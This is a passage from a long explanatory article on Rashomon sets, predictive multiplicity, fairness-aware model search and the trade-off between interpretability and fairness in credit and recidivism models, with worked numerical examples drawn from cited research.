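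A lender with such a list could compute every tree's approval-rate ratio, drop the trees that penalise higher incomes, and choose from the rest. It could also check whether it needs a particular feature. On the COMPAS data, the number of earlier offences was very important in some good trees but not necessarily in all. If a feature that stands in for race is unimportant in some good trees, the lender could consider those trees.

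TreeFARMS works only for small trees built from yes-or-no features. According to Heilmann and colleagues, the most common method for other types of model is to train repeatedly from different random starting points and keep the models within the margin. A developer can change the random seed (the number from which a program generates its random choices) or train on a different random sample of the records. A later section covers programs that search over other settings automatically.

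Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) tested this kind of search in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* They trained up to 100 versions of a model, chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on a separate set of records, and measured its gap again on a test set. On Adult, a benchmark of census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000, the chosen version's gap was smaller than the average version's by 0.045 for decision trees and 0.017 for logistic regression. For random forests, it was smaller by 0.010 with resampling and 0.006 with new seeds. The chosen forests also predicted slightly better than the average version, but the chosen logistic regression predicted worse. On the much smaller German Credit data set, where the gap was already small, the search produced no significant improvement.

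The chosen version was often not the fairest on the test set. Among random forests, it was the fairest in 30% to 37% of searches on Adult and in fewer than 2% on German Credit. Choosing a model without using the test set will therefore often mean rejecting one that later turns out to be fairer.

Instead of waiting for a fair model to turn up, Coston and colleagues search for one directly:

minimise disparity(f), subject to L(f) ≤ limit

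This reverses the problem that Agarwal and colleagues solved, in which the lender limits the disparity and minimises the error. It suits a lender that knows how many defaults it can afford but not how large a gap between groups is acceptable. The method uses the same kind of repeated, weighted training, but penalises excess error instead of excess disparity. It also returns a random mixture of models, though Coston and colleagues reduce the mixture to at most two models.

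They tried the method on 7,414 personal loan applications from Commonwealth Bank of Australia, comparing applicants from disadvantaged regions with everyone else. The bank had funded only 45% of the applications, so the researchers simulated whether each applicant would default, using risks estimated from the funded loans. Their models reduced the gap in average predicted risk between the two groups while keeping an AUC comparable to that of ordinary models. Evaluating the models on funded applicants alone made the gaps look smaller than they were. The simulation assumed, as reject inference does, that funding depends only on recorded features, so it did not test that assumption.

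The same method can maximise the disparity, which gives an auditor the full range among good models. Coston and colleagues examined logistic regression models that used only age and earlier offences and whose training loss was within 1% of COMPAS's. The difference between the average predictions for Black and white defendants ranged from −0.06 to 0.12, compared with 0.19 for COMPAS. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, compared with 0.17 for COMPAS. A court could therefore have had a much smaller disparity at similar accuracy, though none of these models would have eliminated the gap among defendants who did not reoffend.

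### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

A large Rashomon set also makes it more likely that at least one good model is simple. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), by Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr, shows that a large set guarantees this under suitable assumptions. Suppose every complex model has a simple one close to it that makes nearly the same predictions. If the good models fill a large enough region of the space of models, some of the simple ones must lie inside that region.

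Semenova and colleagues then attributed the set's large size to noise, meaning that the features cannot fully predict the outcome. Two borrowers with identical records may have different outcomes because one loses her job. Such noise makes a model's errors more variable. If a model is wrong about 10% of people, the variance of its error on one person is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If chance then reverses 20% of the outcomes, the model is wrong about 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of people, and the variance rises to 0.19.

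The higher the variance, the less reliably the training error predicts the error on new applicants. The main part of the possible difference between them grows with

√(variance / number of records)

A developer who sees this difference in cross-validation switches to a simpler type of model, such as shallower trees. A larger share of the models of a simpler type are usually good, because each extra level of questions creates many more bad trees than good ones. Semenova and colleagues confirmed this pattern on 19 data sets. Since such a large share of the remaining models are good, the developer may find an even simpler one among them.

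In another experiment, they reversed up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 data sets, and on average the number of good trees rose. The noisy COMPAS and FICO credit data already had more good trees than cleaner data sets such as Monk1.

The researchers acknowledge that the link between noise and the number of good models rests mainly on experiments rather than proofs. They also counted every wrong prediction equally. A measure that penalizes confident mistakes very heavily could allow a single unusual record to determine which models count as good, leaving only a few.

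The argument fails where simple models cannot imitate complex ones. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) explicitly requires close imitation and sufficient noise. The gesture and forest data in the previous section probably fail the imitation condition, since logistic regression did far worse on them than boosted trees. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues also concede in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) that data with an extremely small Rashomon set are easy to construct, although most real tabular datasets seem to have a large one.

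Even where the argument holds, a simpler model may not be readable. Semenova and colleagues found that noise lowers the best number of trees in a boosted model, but a model with 200 trees instead of 500 is still a black box. Noise also depends on what the lender records. If the lender obtained better information about applicants' jobs, repayment would become more predictable and complex models might gain an advantage. The argument gives a lender good reason to look for an accurate, readable model of repayment, but the lender still has to build one and compare it with the alternatives.

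### How much fairness the set contains

Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, calculated how much fairness a lender could gain within a given margin of accuracy. They considered every possible way of approving or refusing a fixed list of applicants, whether or not a training program could produce it. They began with the most accurate decisions possible, which approve everyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying. Reversing the decision for someone with probability p of repaying lowers the expected number of correct predictions by |2p − 1|. As in Menon and Williamson's formula, this loss is small for applicants near the cut-off, such as 0.1 for someone with a 45% chance of repaying.

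Suppose 500 people from each of two groups apply, and the lender approves 300 from the first and 213 from the second, the same rates as model A. To raise the ratio of the approval rates to 0.80, it must approve 27 more from the second group. If each of those 27 has a 45% chance of repaying, the lender makes 2.7 fewer correct predictions on average, which lowers accuracy by 0.0027.

A model drawn at random from the set is unlikely to make these particular changes. It reverses decisions in both groups and in both directions, so most of the effect on the ratio cancels out. On three benchmark data sets, Dai and colleagues found that random models were much less fair than the fairest ones. The fairest models had equal approval rates and lost less than 0.005 in accuracy on German Credit and on a large set of health records, and slightly more than 0.02 on Adult.

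The number of models in the set grows extremely fast as the margin widens. For N applicants it is roughly Bᴺ, where B rises from 1 towards 2. For the 1,000 people in German Credit, raising the margin from 0.005 to 0.02 increases B from 1.16 to 1.32, and the number of models from about 5 × 10⁶⁵ to 6 × 10¹¹⁹. Dai and colleagues therefore advise companies to search with the largest margin they can accept. But nearly all the models in a large set are close to the edge of the margin, so a lender that picked one at random would lose almost the full 0.02 in accuracy and might gain little fairness.

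Drawing many models and keeping the fairest works better, but not on every dataset. With a margin of 0.02 on German Credit, the fairest of 40 random models would typically have a gap 46% smaller than the most accurate one's. On the health records, random draws from the full set achieved little, though draws from linear models did better.

The results for the fairest models are upper limits on what most lenders could achieve, because the method in effect sets a separate threshold for each group, which not every lender is allowed to do.

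Unequal repayment rates also limit the gains, because a model that approves groups at the same rate must make mistakes if they repay at different rates. In the earlier example of two groups with 500 and 250 creditworthy applicants, the lender would make at least 250 mistakes among 2,000 people, so its accuracy could not exceed 0.875. Laufer and colleagues prove a general version of this limit and argue that it rarely matters in practice, because few real models are accurate enough to reach it. They also prove that finding the fairest model can take an impractical amount of computing. A lender with complete information about the applicants can still efficiently find one almost as fair.

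### When equally good models disagree

Having a variety of models lets a lender choose a fairer one, but it also leads to the objection that an applicant whom only the chosen model refuses seems to have been unlucky, since the lender could just as well have used another. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026) similarly argues that when a large share of models are good, the chosen one reflects random variation in the data instead of a stable pattern.

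Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun (2020) proposed two ways to measure conflicting predictions among models of nearly equal accuracy in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one alternative model. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions would change under any single alternative. Suppose a lender has two alternatives that are nearly as accurate as its current model. One would reverse the decisions for 50 of 1,000 applicants, and the other would reverse them for a different 50. The ambiguity is 10% and the discrepancy is 5%.

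Dai and colleagues worked out who is most exposed. In a large data set, the chance that a random model from their set reverses the most accurate decision for an applicant is

1 / (1 + e^(C × |2p − 1|))

where C gets smaller as the margin widens. If C is 6, the chance is 50% for someone whose probability of repaying is 0.5, 23% for someone at 0.6 and 3% for someone at 0.8. With a margin of 0.02, random models reversed 12% of decisions on average in German Credit, 7% in Adult and 5% in the health records.

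Most of these reversals affect people whose records leave it unclear whether they would repay. Any lender must set a cut-off somewhere, and a different model would refuse other people with equally uncertain prospects. The objection is stronger when models disagree about someone with a clear record, which happens more often as the margin widens. On the German Credit dataset, reversals at a very small margin almost never affected people with less than a 40% or more than a 60% chance of a positive outcome. At a margin of 0.02, they affected people with chances from about 10% to 90%. A wider margin gives the lender more room to improve fairness but makes more of its decisions depend on the choice of model.

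Searching for a fairer model also changes whose decisions are reversed. On German Credit, random models with a margin of 0.004 reversed decisions for 6.2% of women and 5.1% of men. The model with equal approval rates reversed them for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men. Dai and colleagues count this as exposing women to more inconsistent decisions. However, their method closes the gap by moving women from refusal to approval and men from approval to refusal. The 3.3% of men therefore have the most reason to complain, and the lender can at least tell them why it chose this model over the others.

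Disagreement between models also makes advice to applicants less reliable. The applicant with scorecard E scored 44 and could reach 52, two points above the pass mark, by paying off debt. If the lender then replaces the card with an equally accurate one that gives her three points fewer, she fails again with 49. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, look for the smallest change that would secure approval under every model in an approximation of the Rashomon set. For a linear model, the applicant's changed record x must satisfy

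score(x) − √(2ε × uncertainty(x)) ≥ pass mark

The uncertainty is high where the data do not determine the relevant weights well. Such advice is safer, but the applicant may have to do more to follow it, such as reaching 53 points instead of 50. It also covers only models with the same features and form, so it is not guaranteed to hold if the lender changes either.

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an arbitrary decision by a single organisation is usually not a special moral wrong. They worry that many organisations may use the same algorithm, or different algorithms trained on the same data, and shut the same people out everywhere. Suppose five lenders each refuse 15% of creditworthy applicants. Out of every 100,000 such applicants, all five lenders refuse about 8 if their mistakes are unrelated, but 15,000 if they use the same model.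 Each lender's accuracy is the same in both cases, so ordinary model selection would not reveal the difference.

### Averaging, abstaining and lotteries

One remedy is to average many near-equal models, so that an applicant's result does not depend on a single random seed. Whether the average is still readable depends on the type of model. Averaging the scores of additive models gives another additive model. If a late payment adds 0.9 to the risk score in one model and 0.5 in another, it adds 0.7 in the average, and the lender can still draw one curve for each feature. The logistic loss of the averaged model cannot exceed the average loss of the originals, so the averaged model stays within the margin by that measure. Averaging gives no such guarantee for fairness, so the lender would have to check the approval-rate ratio again.

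Other kinds of readable model lose more readability when averaged. An average of decision trees is a forest, which is hard to follow. An average of several short scorecards may have fractional points and include every question from all of them. Combining models by vote also makes the result harder to read, even when each model is additive, because no single set of curves then determines the decision.

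A lender can instead abstain, making no automatic decision when the models conflict. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Emily Black, Klas Leino and Matt Fredrikson, 2022) combines voting with abstention. The method gives an answer only if the majority is too large to be plausibly due to chance. With 20 models and the usual 5% significance test, at least 15 must agree. Applicants who get no answer could go to a loan officer or, in one of the hybrid arrangements described in a later section, to a second model.

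Abstaining lets the lender tell an applicant that her case is uncertain, but it doesn't make the decision less arbitrary if two loan officers would judge her differently. The lender also has to check whether one group is referred more often, since on German Credit and the health records the disadvantaged group had more people close to the cut-off. Each model can remain readable, but explaining a referral requires comparing all of them.

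Neither remedy prevents the same people from being refused everywhere. If all lenders averaged over the same set of models trained on the same records, they would make more consistent decisions and refuse more of the same applicants. Creel and Hellman therefore propose adding randomness, so that different organisations make different mistakes. A lender could do this by drawing one readable scorecard at random from its Rashomon set and using it for everybody until the next update. Each applicant would still receive an exact explanation of her score, though a refusal might be partly due to which scorecard the lender drew.

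## Searching for a model under several criteria at once

A lender that retrains its model with new random seeds keeps the same features, type of model and settings. A wider search varies these too, and developers often use automated machine learning (AutoML) software to run it. Most of this software searches for the model that predicts best, but researchers have adapted some of it to consider fairness or readability as well.

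### The steps of a search

Before it sees any results, the lender should write down the measures, the groups to compare, any minimum scores or weights, and how it will choose among the models that pass. Otherwise it may be tempted to lower a minimum that a favourite model has narrowly missed.

It then defines the candidates by listing the ways of preparing the data, the types of model and the range of each setting. The search can select any candidate on this list, but nothing else. Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023) warn in *Can Fairness be Automated?* that if the list includes fairness methods that decide partly at random, the chosen model may also decide partly at random.

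The program proposes a candidate, trains it, and measures every criterion on the validation set. It uses the results to propose the next candidate and continues until time runs out or further searching would gain little. Finally, the lender measures the chosen model on a test set not used in the search.

Search programs differ mainly in how they propose candidates. The simplest method, random search, ignores earlier results. This wastes time if each candidate takes hours to train or if few candidates meet the conditions.

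### Searching under a fairness limit

Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, use earlier results to look for the most accurate model within a fairness limit. Their program fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the candidates tried so far. For any untried settings x, it predicts the validation error f(x) and how uncertain that prediction is. A second Gaussian process does the same for the disparity c(x), such as the difference between two groups' approval rates. The program then trains the candidate with the highest value of

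E[max(0, f_best − f(x))] × P(c(x) ≤ ε)

Here f_best is the lowest error among the fair models found so far, and ε is the largest disparity the lender allows. The first factor is the expected improvement in error, and the second is the chance of meeting the limit.

Suppose the best fair model so far has an error, f_best, of 0.145. The program predicts an error of 0.140 for settings X and 0.146 for settings Y, each with a standard deviation of 0.010. The expected improvement is 0.0070 for X and 0.0035 for Y, which is above zero because Y's error might turn out lower than predicted. If X has a 20% chance of meeting the fairness limit and Y a 70% chance, multiplying each expected improvement by that chance gives 0.0014 for X and 0.0025 for Y, so the program trains a model with settings Y. Until it has found one fair model, it has no f_best to improve on and picks the settings most likely to meet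 the limit.

Perrone and colleagues tested the method on Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, with a limit of 0.05 on the difference in positive predictions. When tuning random forests on Adult, the method reached its best fair model five times faster than random search. In one run, a standard version that minimized only error kept returning to accurate but unfair settings and never found a fair model.

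They also compared it with other fairness methods on linear models, with a fairness limit of 0.10 and 100 tries each. A method that builds the fairness condition into training had the lowest error, by 1.1 to 2.2 percentage points. The search came second on all three data sets, although it changed only the ordinary settings. It can be used with any type of model and several fairness limits at once, and the lender doesn't need to know an applicant's group when making a decision.

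Settings that keep a model simple, such as the maximum depth of the trees in a random forest, mattered most for fairness. A heavily restricted model gives everyone similar predictions, so the groups also get similar ones. At the extreme, it predicts the same outcome for everybody and has no disparity. In one run on the Adult dataset, random search found a fair model that was no more accurate than predicting a low income for every person.

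Perrone and colleagues measured these errors on the same validation records they used to choose the models, so the errors are probably somewhat too low.

### Searching for a whole front

A lender that has not settled on a limit can search for the Pareto front instead and choose a model from it afterwards. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023) do this for accuracy and readability in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*. They measure accuracy by AUC, and readability by the share of features a model uses, the share of possible feature pairs that interact, and the share of features whose effect may change direction. The effect of income changes direction, for example, if higher income lowers the predicted risk up to $80,000 and raises it after that.

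They count interactions strictly. If income interacts with debt and debt interacts with age, they also count income and age as a pair. Testing whether a feature's effect ever changes direction is hard, so they assume that it may unless the training program was required to keep it in one direction.

The search tunes boosted trees. Each candidate combines the usual settings with a division of the features into groups. One group holds the features that the model may not use. Features in any other group may interact only with each other. Each of these groups either has fixed directions, meaning that the prediction can only rise or only fall as a given feature increases, or does not. A lender's candidate might exclude postal code, group late payments and credit use together with fixed directions, and put income in its own group without a fixed direction.

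The search imitates evolution. It starts with 100 candidates and in each round combines and alters some of the better ones to produce ten more. It might copy a group of features from one candidate into another, or move a few features between groups at random. The program then trains the new candidates and keeps the best 100. It ranks first those that no other candidate beats, and breaks ties in favor of those in thinly covered parts of the front.

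In one example, the models predict days with high ozone levels from 72 features. The table lists the competing models and some of the models from the front (marked "search"), with the shares converted into counts.

| Model | AUC | Features used | Interacting pairs | Effects that may change direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees tuned for AUC | 0.915 | 72 | 2,556 | 72 |
| Search, most accurate | 0.906 | 31 | 378 | 31 |
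| Explainable boosting machine | 0.902 | 72 | about 20 | 72 |
| Linear model | 0.894 | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| Search, five features | 0.878 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Search, one feature | 0.802 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The five-feature model has no interactions, so it is additive and a reader could draw it as five curves. Its AUC is 0.037 below that of the best boosted trees. The most accurate model from the search is only 0.009 below them, but it has 378 interacting pairs of features, which nobody could follow. A lender that considered only the most accurate models on the front would gain little readability over boosted trees.

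Schneider and colleagues repeated the comparison on 20 data sets, with eight hours of computing for each method and a third of the records held out for testing. The search found a model that matched or beat the competing one on all four measures, and beat it on at least one, for 81% of random forests, 46% of explainable boosting machines (EBMs), 40% of boosted trees and 30% of linear models.

The figure for EBMs overstates the gain in readability. An EBM uses every feature, and the standard version could not guarantee the direction of an effect, so it automatically got the worst score on two of the three readability measures. Yet a reader can see each of its curves and where they change direction. The researchers acknowledge that a model with good scores may still be complex, though they expect it to be easier to interpret. The scores help narrow down the candidates, but somebody still has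 to try reading the models that remain.

The front in these tests did not include fairness. A lender could add the approval-rate ratio as a fifth criterion, but more models would then qualify for the front, because each needs to be a good compromise in only one respect. Searching for the whole front also wastes effort if the lender already knows its fairness limit. In Perrone and colleagues' tests, two programs that searched this way found a better front overall but worse models within the fairness limit, because many of the models they tried were outside it.

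### Searches that include the data

Simões and Correia (2026), in *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML*, extended the search to the training data, so the program also chose which records and features to use. They combined predictive performance and fairness into a single score, weighted 80% and 20%, with fairness treated as a penalty.

On three data sets, their fairness measures improved by 14.5% on average compared with a search for performance alone, while predictive performance fell by 9.4%. Results varied widely between data sets. On credit card data, the gap in positive predictions fell by 30%, but the share of true cases detected dropped from 37% to 26%. On Adult, the gap in error rates remained at 0.97, close to its maximum of 1. The researchers compared every combination of age group, race and sex, and some combinations probably contained too few people for a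 reliable rate.

The search that included fairness also chose simpler models, such as logistic regression, more often, although the score did not reward simplicity. This fits Perrone and colleagues' finding about restricted models. The same search used about 36% less data, which Simões and Correia think may have contributed to both the gain in fairness and the loss of performance.

Other recent work produces a set of models with different trade-offs (a Pareto front) instead of a single best model. In *FairRF*, d'Aloisio, Moussa and colleagues (2026) search over the settings of a random forest and the share of training records in which the program swaps the person's group, for example from female to male. Swapping makes group membership less useful for prediction. They report that the search made models significantly fairer while keeping their predictions about as good.

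Computing a Pareto front may soon take little more time than training a single model. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* trains one neural network that covers a range of compromises between accuracy and fairness. On the Adult dataset, this 2026 method took about 1.2 times as long as training an ordinary classifier.

The candidates also need to include more than the most accurate types of model. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that two foundation models for tables, TabICLv2 and TabPFNv2.5, had the highest average accuracy of the models tested but were also in the least fair part of the front. A lender that tried only the top models on an accuracy benchmark might therefore start with the wrong candidates.

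### Why the winner looks better than it is

A search picks the candidate with the best measured result, which may partly be due to luck. Suppose 200 candidates all have a true approval-rate ratio of 0.78, and the lender measures each with an independent standard error of 0.02. That is roughly the precision it would get from 2,700 applicants in each group. The highest of 200 such measurements is on average about 2.75 standard errors too high:

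0.78 + 2.75 × 0.02 ≈ 0.835

None of the 200 candidates meets the minimum of 0.80, but about 32 would appear to, and the winner appears to exceed it comfortably. With just ten candidates, the chance that at least one appears to pass is still 82%.

In practice, a lender measures all its candidates on the same validation records, so their errors are partly the same. If three-quarters of the error variance is common to all 200, the best appears to score about 0.807 on average, which is a smaller overestimate but still enough to pass.

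Real candidates also differ in their true ratios. If those ratios have a standard deviation of 0.02 around 0.78, and the measurement errors are again independent, the winner's measured ratio averages about 0.858 and its true ratio about 0.819. The winner is then fairer than the average candidate, but only half of the apparent gain is real.

Accuracy measurements and whole fronts have the same problem. Weerts and colleagues point out that models chosen on validation data may break the constraint or drop off the front on new data. This happens in the ozone example, where at least three of the 16 models on the full list are worse on the held-out records than another listed model by several measures and better by none.

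Fairness measurements can also overstate a disparity, as they will tend to when a lender reports the largest gap among many small groups. There is no reason to expect this error to cancel out the luck that makes the selected model look fairer than it is.

The main remedy is to measure the chosen model's ratio on an untouched test set. On new records, the measured ratio of a model whose true ratio is 0.78 averages 0.78 again. That measurement still has a 16% chance of reaching 0.80, so the lender should also require a margin. If the lender required a test result of at least 0.833, with the same standard error, a model just below the 0.80 floor would pass only 5% of the time, and a model at 0.78 about 0.4% of the time. However, a model with a true ratio of 0.84 would fail about 36% of the time.

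If the winner fails on the test set, the lender cannot keep trying the runners-up on the same records, because the test set would gradually become another validation set. The lender could decide beforehand to test five finalists and raise the required ratio to about 0.847. Without a test set, it would have to require a ratio of about 0.87 on the validation set to allow for all 200 candidates, which might rule out every good model.

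More records also help, because four times as many would halve both the standard error and the required margin. When a group is small, Weerts and colleagues suggest sampling it more heavily, but without placing an excessive burden on people who are already marginalised.

### When to stop searching

A lender searching for a less discriminatory model can always train another one, so it needs a rule for when to stop. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for searches that repeat a random training procedure. The lender considers only models that meet its business needs, such as a minimum accuracy, and tracks the smallest gap in approval rates between groups found so far. It stops when one more model is unlikely to reduce that gap by enough to justify training it.

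After t models, with a smallest gap of u, the rule limits the expected gain from the next model to

u × [1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))]

The first factor is the largest possible improvement, since a gap can't fall below zero. The bracket is an upper limit on the chance that the next model beats the best so far, and δ is the accepted risk that this limit is wrong at any point in the search. Suppose the smallest gap is 0.06, δ is 0.05, and the lender wants an expected gain of at least 0.005 from each new model. The product is 0.0079 after 50 models, so the lender continues, and 0.0044 after 100, so the lender can stop.

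On average, the 101st model has only about a 1% chance of being the best so far, but the formula gives an upper limit of 7%. The limit is this high because it has to remain valid even if the lender checks the result after every model and chooses when to stop.

The rule assumes that each model is an independent draw from the same procedure. The lender may vary the random seed, or draw the settings at random from a fixed list, but it may not use earlier results to choose the next candidate. The guarantee therefore does not cover Bayesian optimisation or evolutionary search.

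Because the lender can only measure gaps on limited data, it must also assume that the amount by which the best measured gap understates the true gap does not shrink as the search continues. If that amount did shrink, the true gap could be falling faster than the measured one, and the lender might stop too early.

Hays and colleagues tested the rule on the Adult dataset, employment records from Alabama and mortgage applications from New York. They drew samples of 3,000 records and trained logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees thousands of times on each. The gap between white people and everyone else often varied by about 20 percentage points between models, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point on average. Following the rule generally meant training tens of models more than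 necessary.

The guarantee was that the expected gain would exceed the calculated limit in no more than 5% of searches. It held when the researchers used exact gaps but often failed with limited data. For the three ordinary methods, the expected gain never exceeded the limit on the mortgage data, but it did in 16% to 38% of searches on the employment data. For random forests trained with a fairness method, the figure reached 48%.

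Hays and colleagues attribute these failures to violations of the assumption about measured gaps, and consider them an artefact of drawing models from a finite pool. That explanation is doubtful because the inequality they checked is the reverse of the one their proof needs. Until someone resolves this, a lender should treat the rule as a guide, not as proof that it has searched enough.

The result also depends heavily on which costs the lender counts. Training a model in these tests cost about $0.00004. If the lender counted only that and valued a reduction of one percentage point at $1,000, it would have to train billions of models to follow the formula. A sensible threshold has to include the staff time needed to check the models. Even then, the rule covers only one training procedure, and the lender might find a much fairer model by changing the features. The chosen model still needs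 a fresh test, because the rule does not correct its measured gap.

### What automation can get wrong

A program can optimise only the measure it is given, and Weerts and colleagues warn that this measure may be the wrong one. The lender may have overlooked a group that the model harms, or chosen a measure that does not fit the decision. For example, past research often applied the four-fifths rule, which was meant for employment, to other kinds of decisions.

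A model can satisfy even a suitable fairness measure in a bad way, such as equalising selection rates by picking the least qualified people from one group. Weerts and colleagues think a search is unlikely to return anything so extreme, but milder versions are hard to detect. Simões and Correia included the share of positive cases detected in their performance score, to stop the program from scoring well on fairness by predicting the negative outcome for everyone.

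Automation can also hide decisions that people ought to discuss, such as the choice of data, measure and candidate models, because the output may look as if the program produced it alone. Developers may then examine it less carefully than a model they built themselves, and may overlook solutions outside the model. For example, a court worried about wrongly classifying defendants as high-risk could send those classified that way to a community programme instead of jail, which would make each mistake less harmful. Weerts and colleagues suggest that the software should slow users down at important points and ask them to reconsider their choices.

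They still support using these tools. Many developers lack the time or knowledge to compare fairness methods by hand, and some never consider fairness at all. Software can apply good practice by default, such as keeping the test data separate and warning when a group is too small to support a conclusion. A fair model built for one lender may not suit another, but both can use the same search procedure. If the software saves developers time on tuning, they can spend more time on the data and on talking to the people affected.

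These benefits are plausible, but the evidence for them is limited. Weerts and colleagues found that researchers had typically tested such systems on only one to four data sets. They conclude that fairness cannot be automated, although parts of the work can.

### Choosing a point on the front

If a regulator or the lender's policy sets a limit, a constrained search is simpler and faster. Weerts and colleagues generally prefer a front when the right compromise is undecided, because people can see what they would give up with each option before they choose. If the requirement changes, the lender can pick another model from the front without repeating the search.

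The managers responsible for the lending policy should make this choice, rather than the developer alone, after hearing from legal experts, loan officers and people who represent applicants. Managers need to hear from applicants' representatives because they bear the losses from defaults but not the harm to applicants who are wrongly refused. Simões and Correia set the weight on fairness at 20% because it gave the best compromise in their preliminary experiments. A lender that copied this figure would be adopting their judgment about how much fairness matters.

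They will find the choice easier if the developer expresses it in numbers of people. In the five-model table, moving from model A to model B means approving 72 more of every 1,000 applicants from the less favoured group, with five more wrong predictions per 1,000 applicants overall. The developer should also show how many of the extra borrowers would probably default, and how uncertain each figure is. A few clearly different models are enough, since dozens would be too many to compare sensibly.

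A lender can look at a front before choosing and still fix its conditions in advance. It runs a trial search on an earlier year's applications, uses that front to set its limits, and keeps to those limits when it runs the real search on newer records. If the managers instead choose from a list of test results, like the one for the ozone models, they are again choosing a model based on noisy measurements, and the lender needs another set of untouched records to confirm the choice.

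## Where fairness and interpretability work against each other

In the searches described in the previous section, heavily restricted models often had smaller gaps between groups because they gave everyone similar predictions. But a simple model is not necessarily the fairer choice. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that, under certain assumptions, a lender using a simple model can always find a more complex one that accepts people who are more likely to repay and also accepts more people from the disadvantaged group.

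### How averaging hides strong applicants

Kleinberg and Mullainathan consider an organisation that scores applicants and accepts those with the highest scores until it runs out of places. An applicant's true quality, such as her chance of repaying a loan, depends only on her features, not on her group, but fewer members of the disadvantaged group have good features. The organisation cares about efficiency (the average quality of the people it accepts) and equity (the share of them who come from the disadvantaged group).

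A simple model, in their definition, sorts applicants into cells and scores everyone in a cell by the cell's average quality, as a short decision tree does. Each cell fixes the values of some features and leaves the others open. For example, one cell might contain every applicant with a steady job, whatever their payment record.

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and only two features affect repayment:

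| Steady job | Clean payment record | Chance of repaying | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 90% | 400 | 100 |
| Yes | No | 60% | 200 | 100 |
| No | Yes | 50% | 200 | 200 |
| No | No | 20% | 200 | 600 |

The lender's simple model uses only one fact about each applicant, whether they have a steady job. Of the 800 applicants with a steady job, 630 would repay, so the model gives all 800 the same score, about 79%. If the lender can make only 240 loans, it has to choose the recipients at random from these 800.

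Now the lender moves the 100 members of group 2 who have both a steady job and a clean record to the top of the ranking. They receive the first 100 loans, and the lender draws the other 140 recipients from the remaining 700 people with steady jobs. The average results are:

| Ranking | Loans to group 1 | Loans to group 2 | Loans repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job only | 180 | 60 | 189 |
| Job only, but strongest of group 2 first | 120 | 120 | 198 |
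| Both features, ignoring group | 192 | 48 | 216 |

Moving these applicants up doubles the loans to group 2 and increases the number repaid. The job-only model had averaged them with people who pay late, so it could not distinguish them. The change helps whenever the lender makes fewer than 800 loans and makes no difference above that number.

The last row shows that a more complex model is not necessarily fairer. Using both features for everyone gives the best repayment, but group 2 receives fewer loans than under the job-only model. The theorem shows only that some more complex model improves on the simple one in both repayment and fairness.

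The general proof uses the same step. If a cell mixes the two groups, the lender can move up some of the cell's best members from the disadvantaged group, or move down some of its weakest members from the advantaged group. The proof is harder when a model already keeps the groups in separate cells. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that such a model must score someone from the advantaged group above someone from the disadvantaged group with identical features, and that reducing this difference improves both measures. The improved model may have to move only some of the people with identical records, so it can involve random decisions like those discussed earlier for fairness methods.

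### An incentive to use group membership

Their second result concerns a lender that cares only about repayment. If the lender knows both features, knowing an applicant's group doesn't help it predict repayment. If it knows only about the job, group does help, because 80% of group 1's members with steady jobs would repay, compared with 75% of group 2's. By ranking on job and group together, the lender would give all 240 loans to group 1 and have 192 repaid instead of 189. Under the same assumptions, any model that averages over different applicants and ignores their group gives the lender an incentive to use group.

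Group membership can even predict repayment better than a feature that affects it. Suppose borrowers repay exactly when they have at least two of three good features, and each feature is present in 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 2. A lender who could ask only one question would do best to ask about group, because about 97% of group 1 would repay, compared with 91% of the people who have any given feature. A search for a very short model could therefore favour a close proxy for group, such as postal code, over a cause of repayment.

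Something similar may have happened in hiring. Some US localities barred employers from asking job applicants about criminal records, to help people with convictions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr, who found that racial disparities in callbacks increased significantly afterward. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see the record used race to guess it.

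### What the result depends on

The theorem requires disadvantage at every level of quality, not just a lower average. In the example, group 1 outnumbers group 2 by four to one in the best row, and the ratio falls in each row below it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also give a case in which the disadvantaged group has a slightly lower average quality, 0.174 against 0.182, but supplies 60% of the very best applicants. For this population, one of the simple models cannot be improved on both measures.

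The proof also lets the improved model use group membership. In the example, the lender ranks a member of group 2 above a member of group 1 with the same record, which may be illegal in the US. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that some disadvantages, such as living in a poor region, are not legally protected traits, and that lawmakers should know the downsides of banning the use of group membership.

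The theorem also assumes that someone knows each applicant's true chance of repaying. A real lender estimates it from limited records, which a complex model may overfit. The theorem also does not cover every readable model. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether it holds for linear models, whose scores need not match the average quality of the people who receive them. An extended version covers any way of dividing up applicants that ignores group membership, so it would apply to a scorecard if each total matched the average risk of the people with that total.

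The improved model may also be readable. The better ranking in the example has only three cells, and a loan officer could learn it in a minute. The result is therefore a good reason to check which people a short model averages together, but it doesn't show that a fair model has to be a black box.

### Who gets a readable decision

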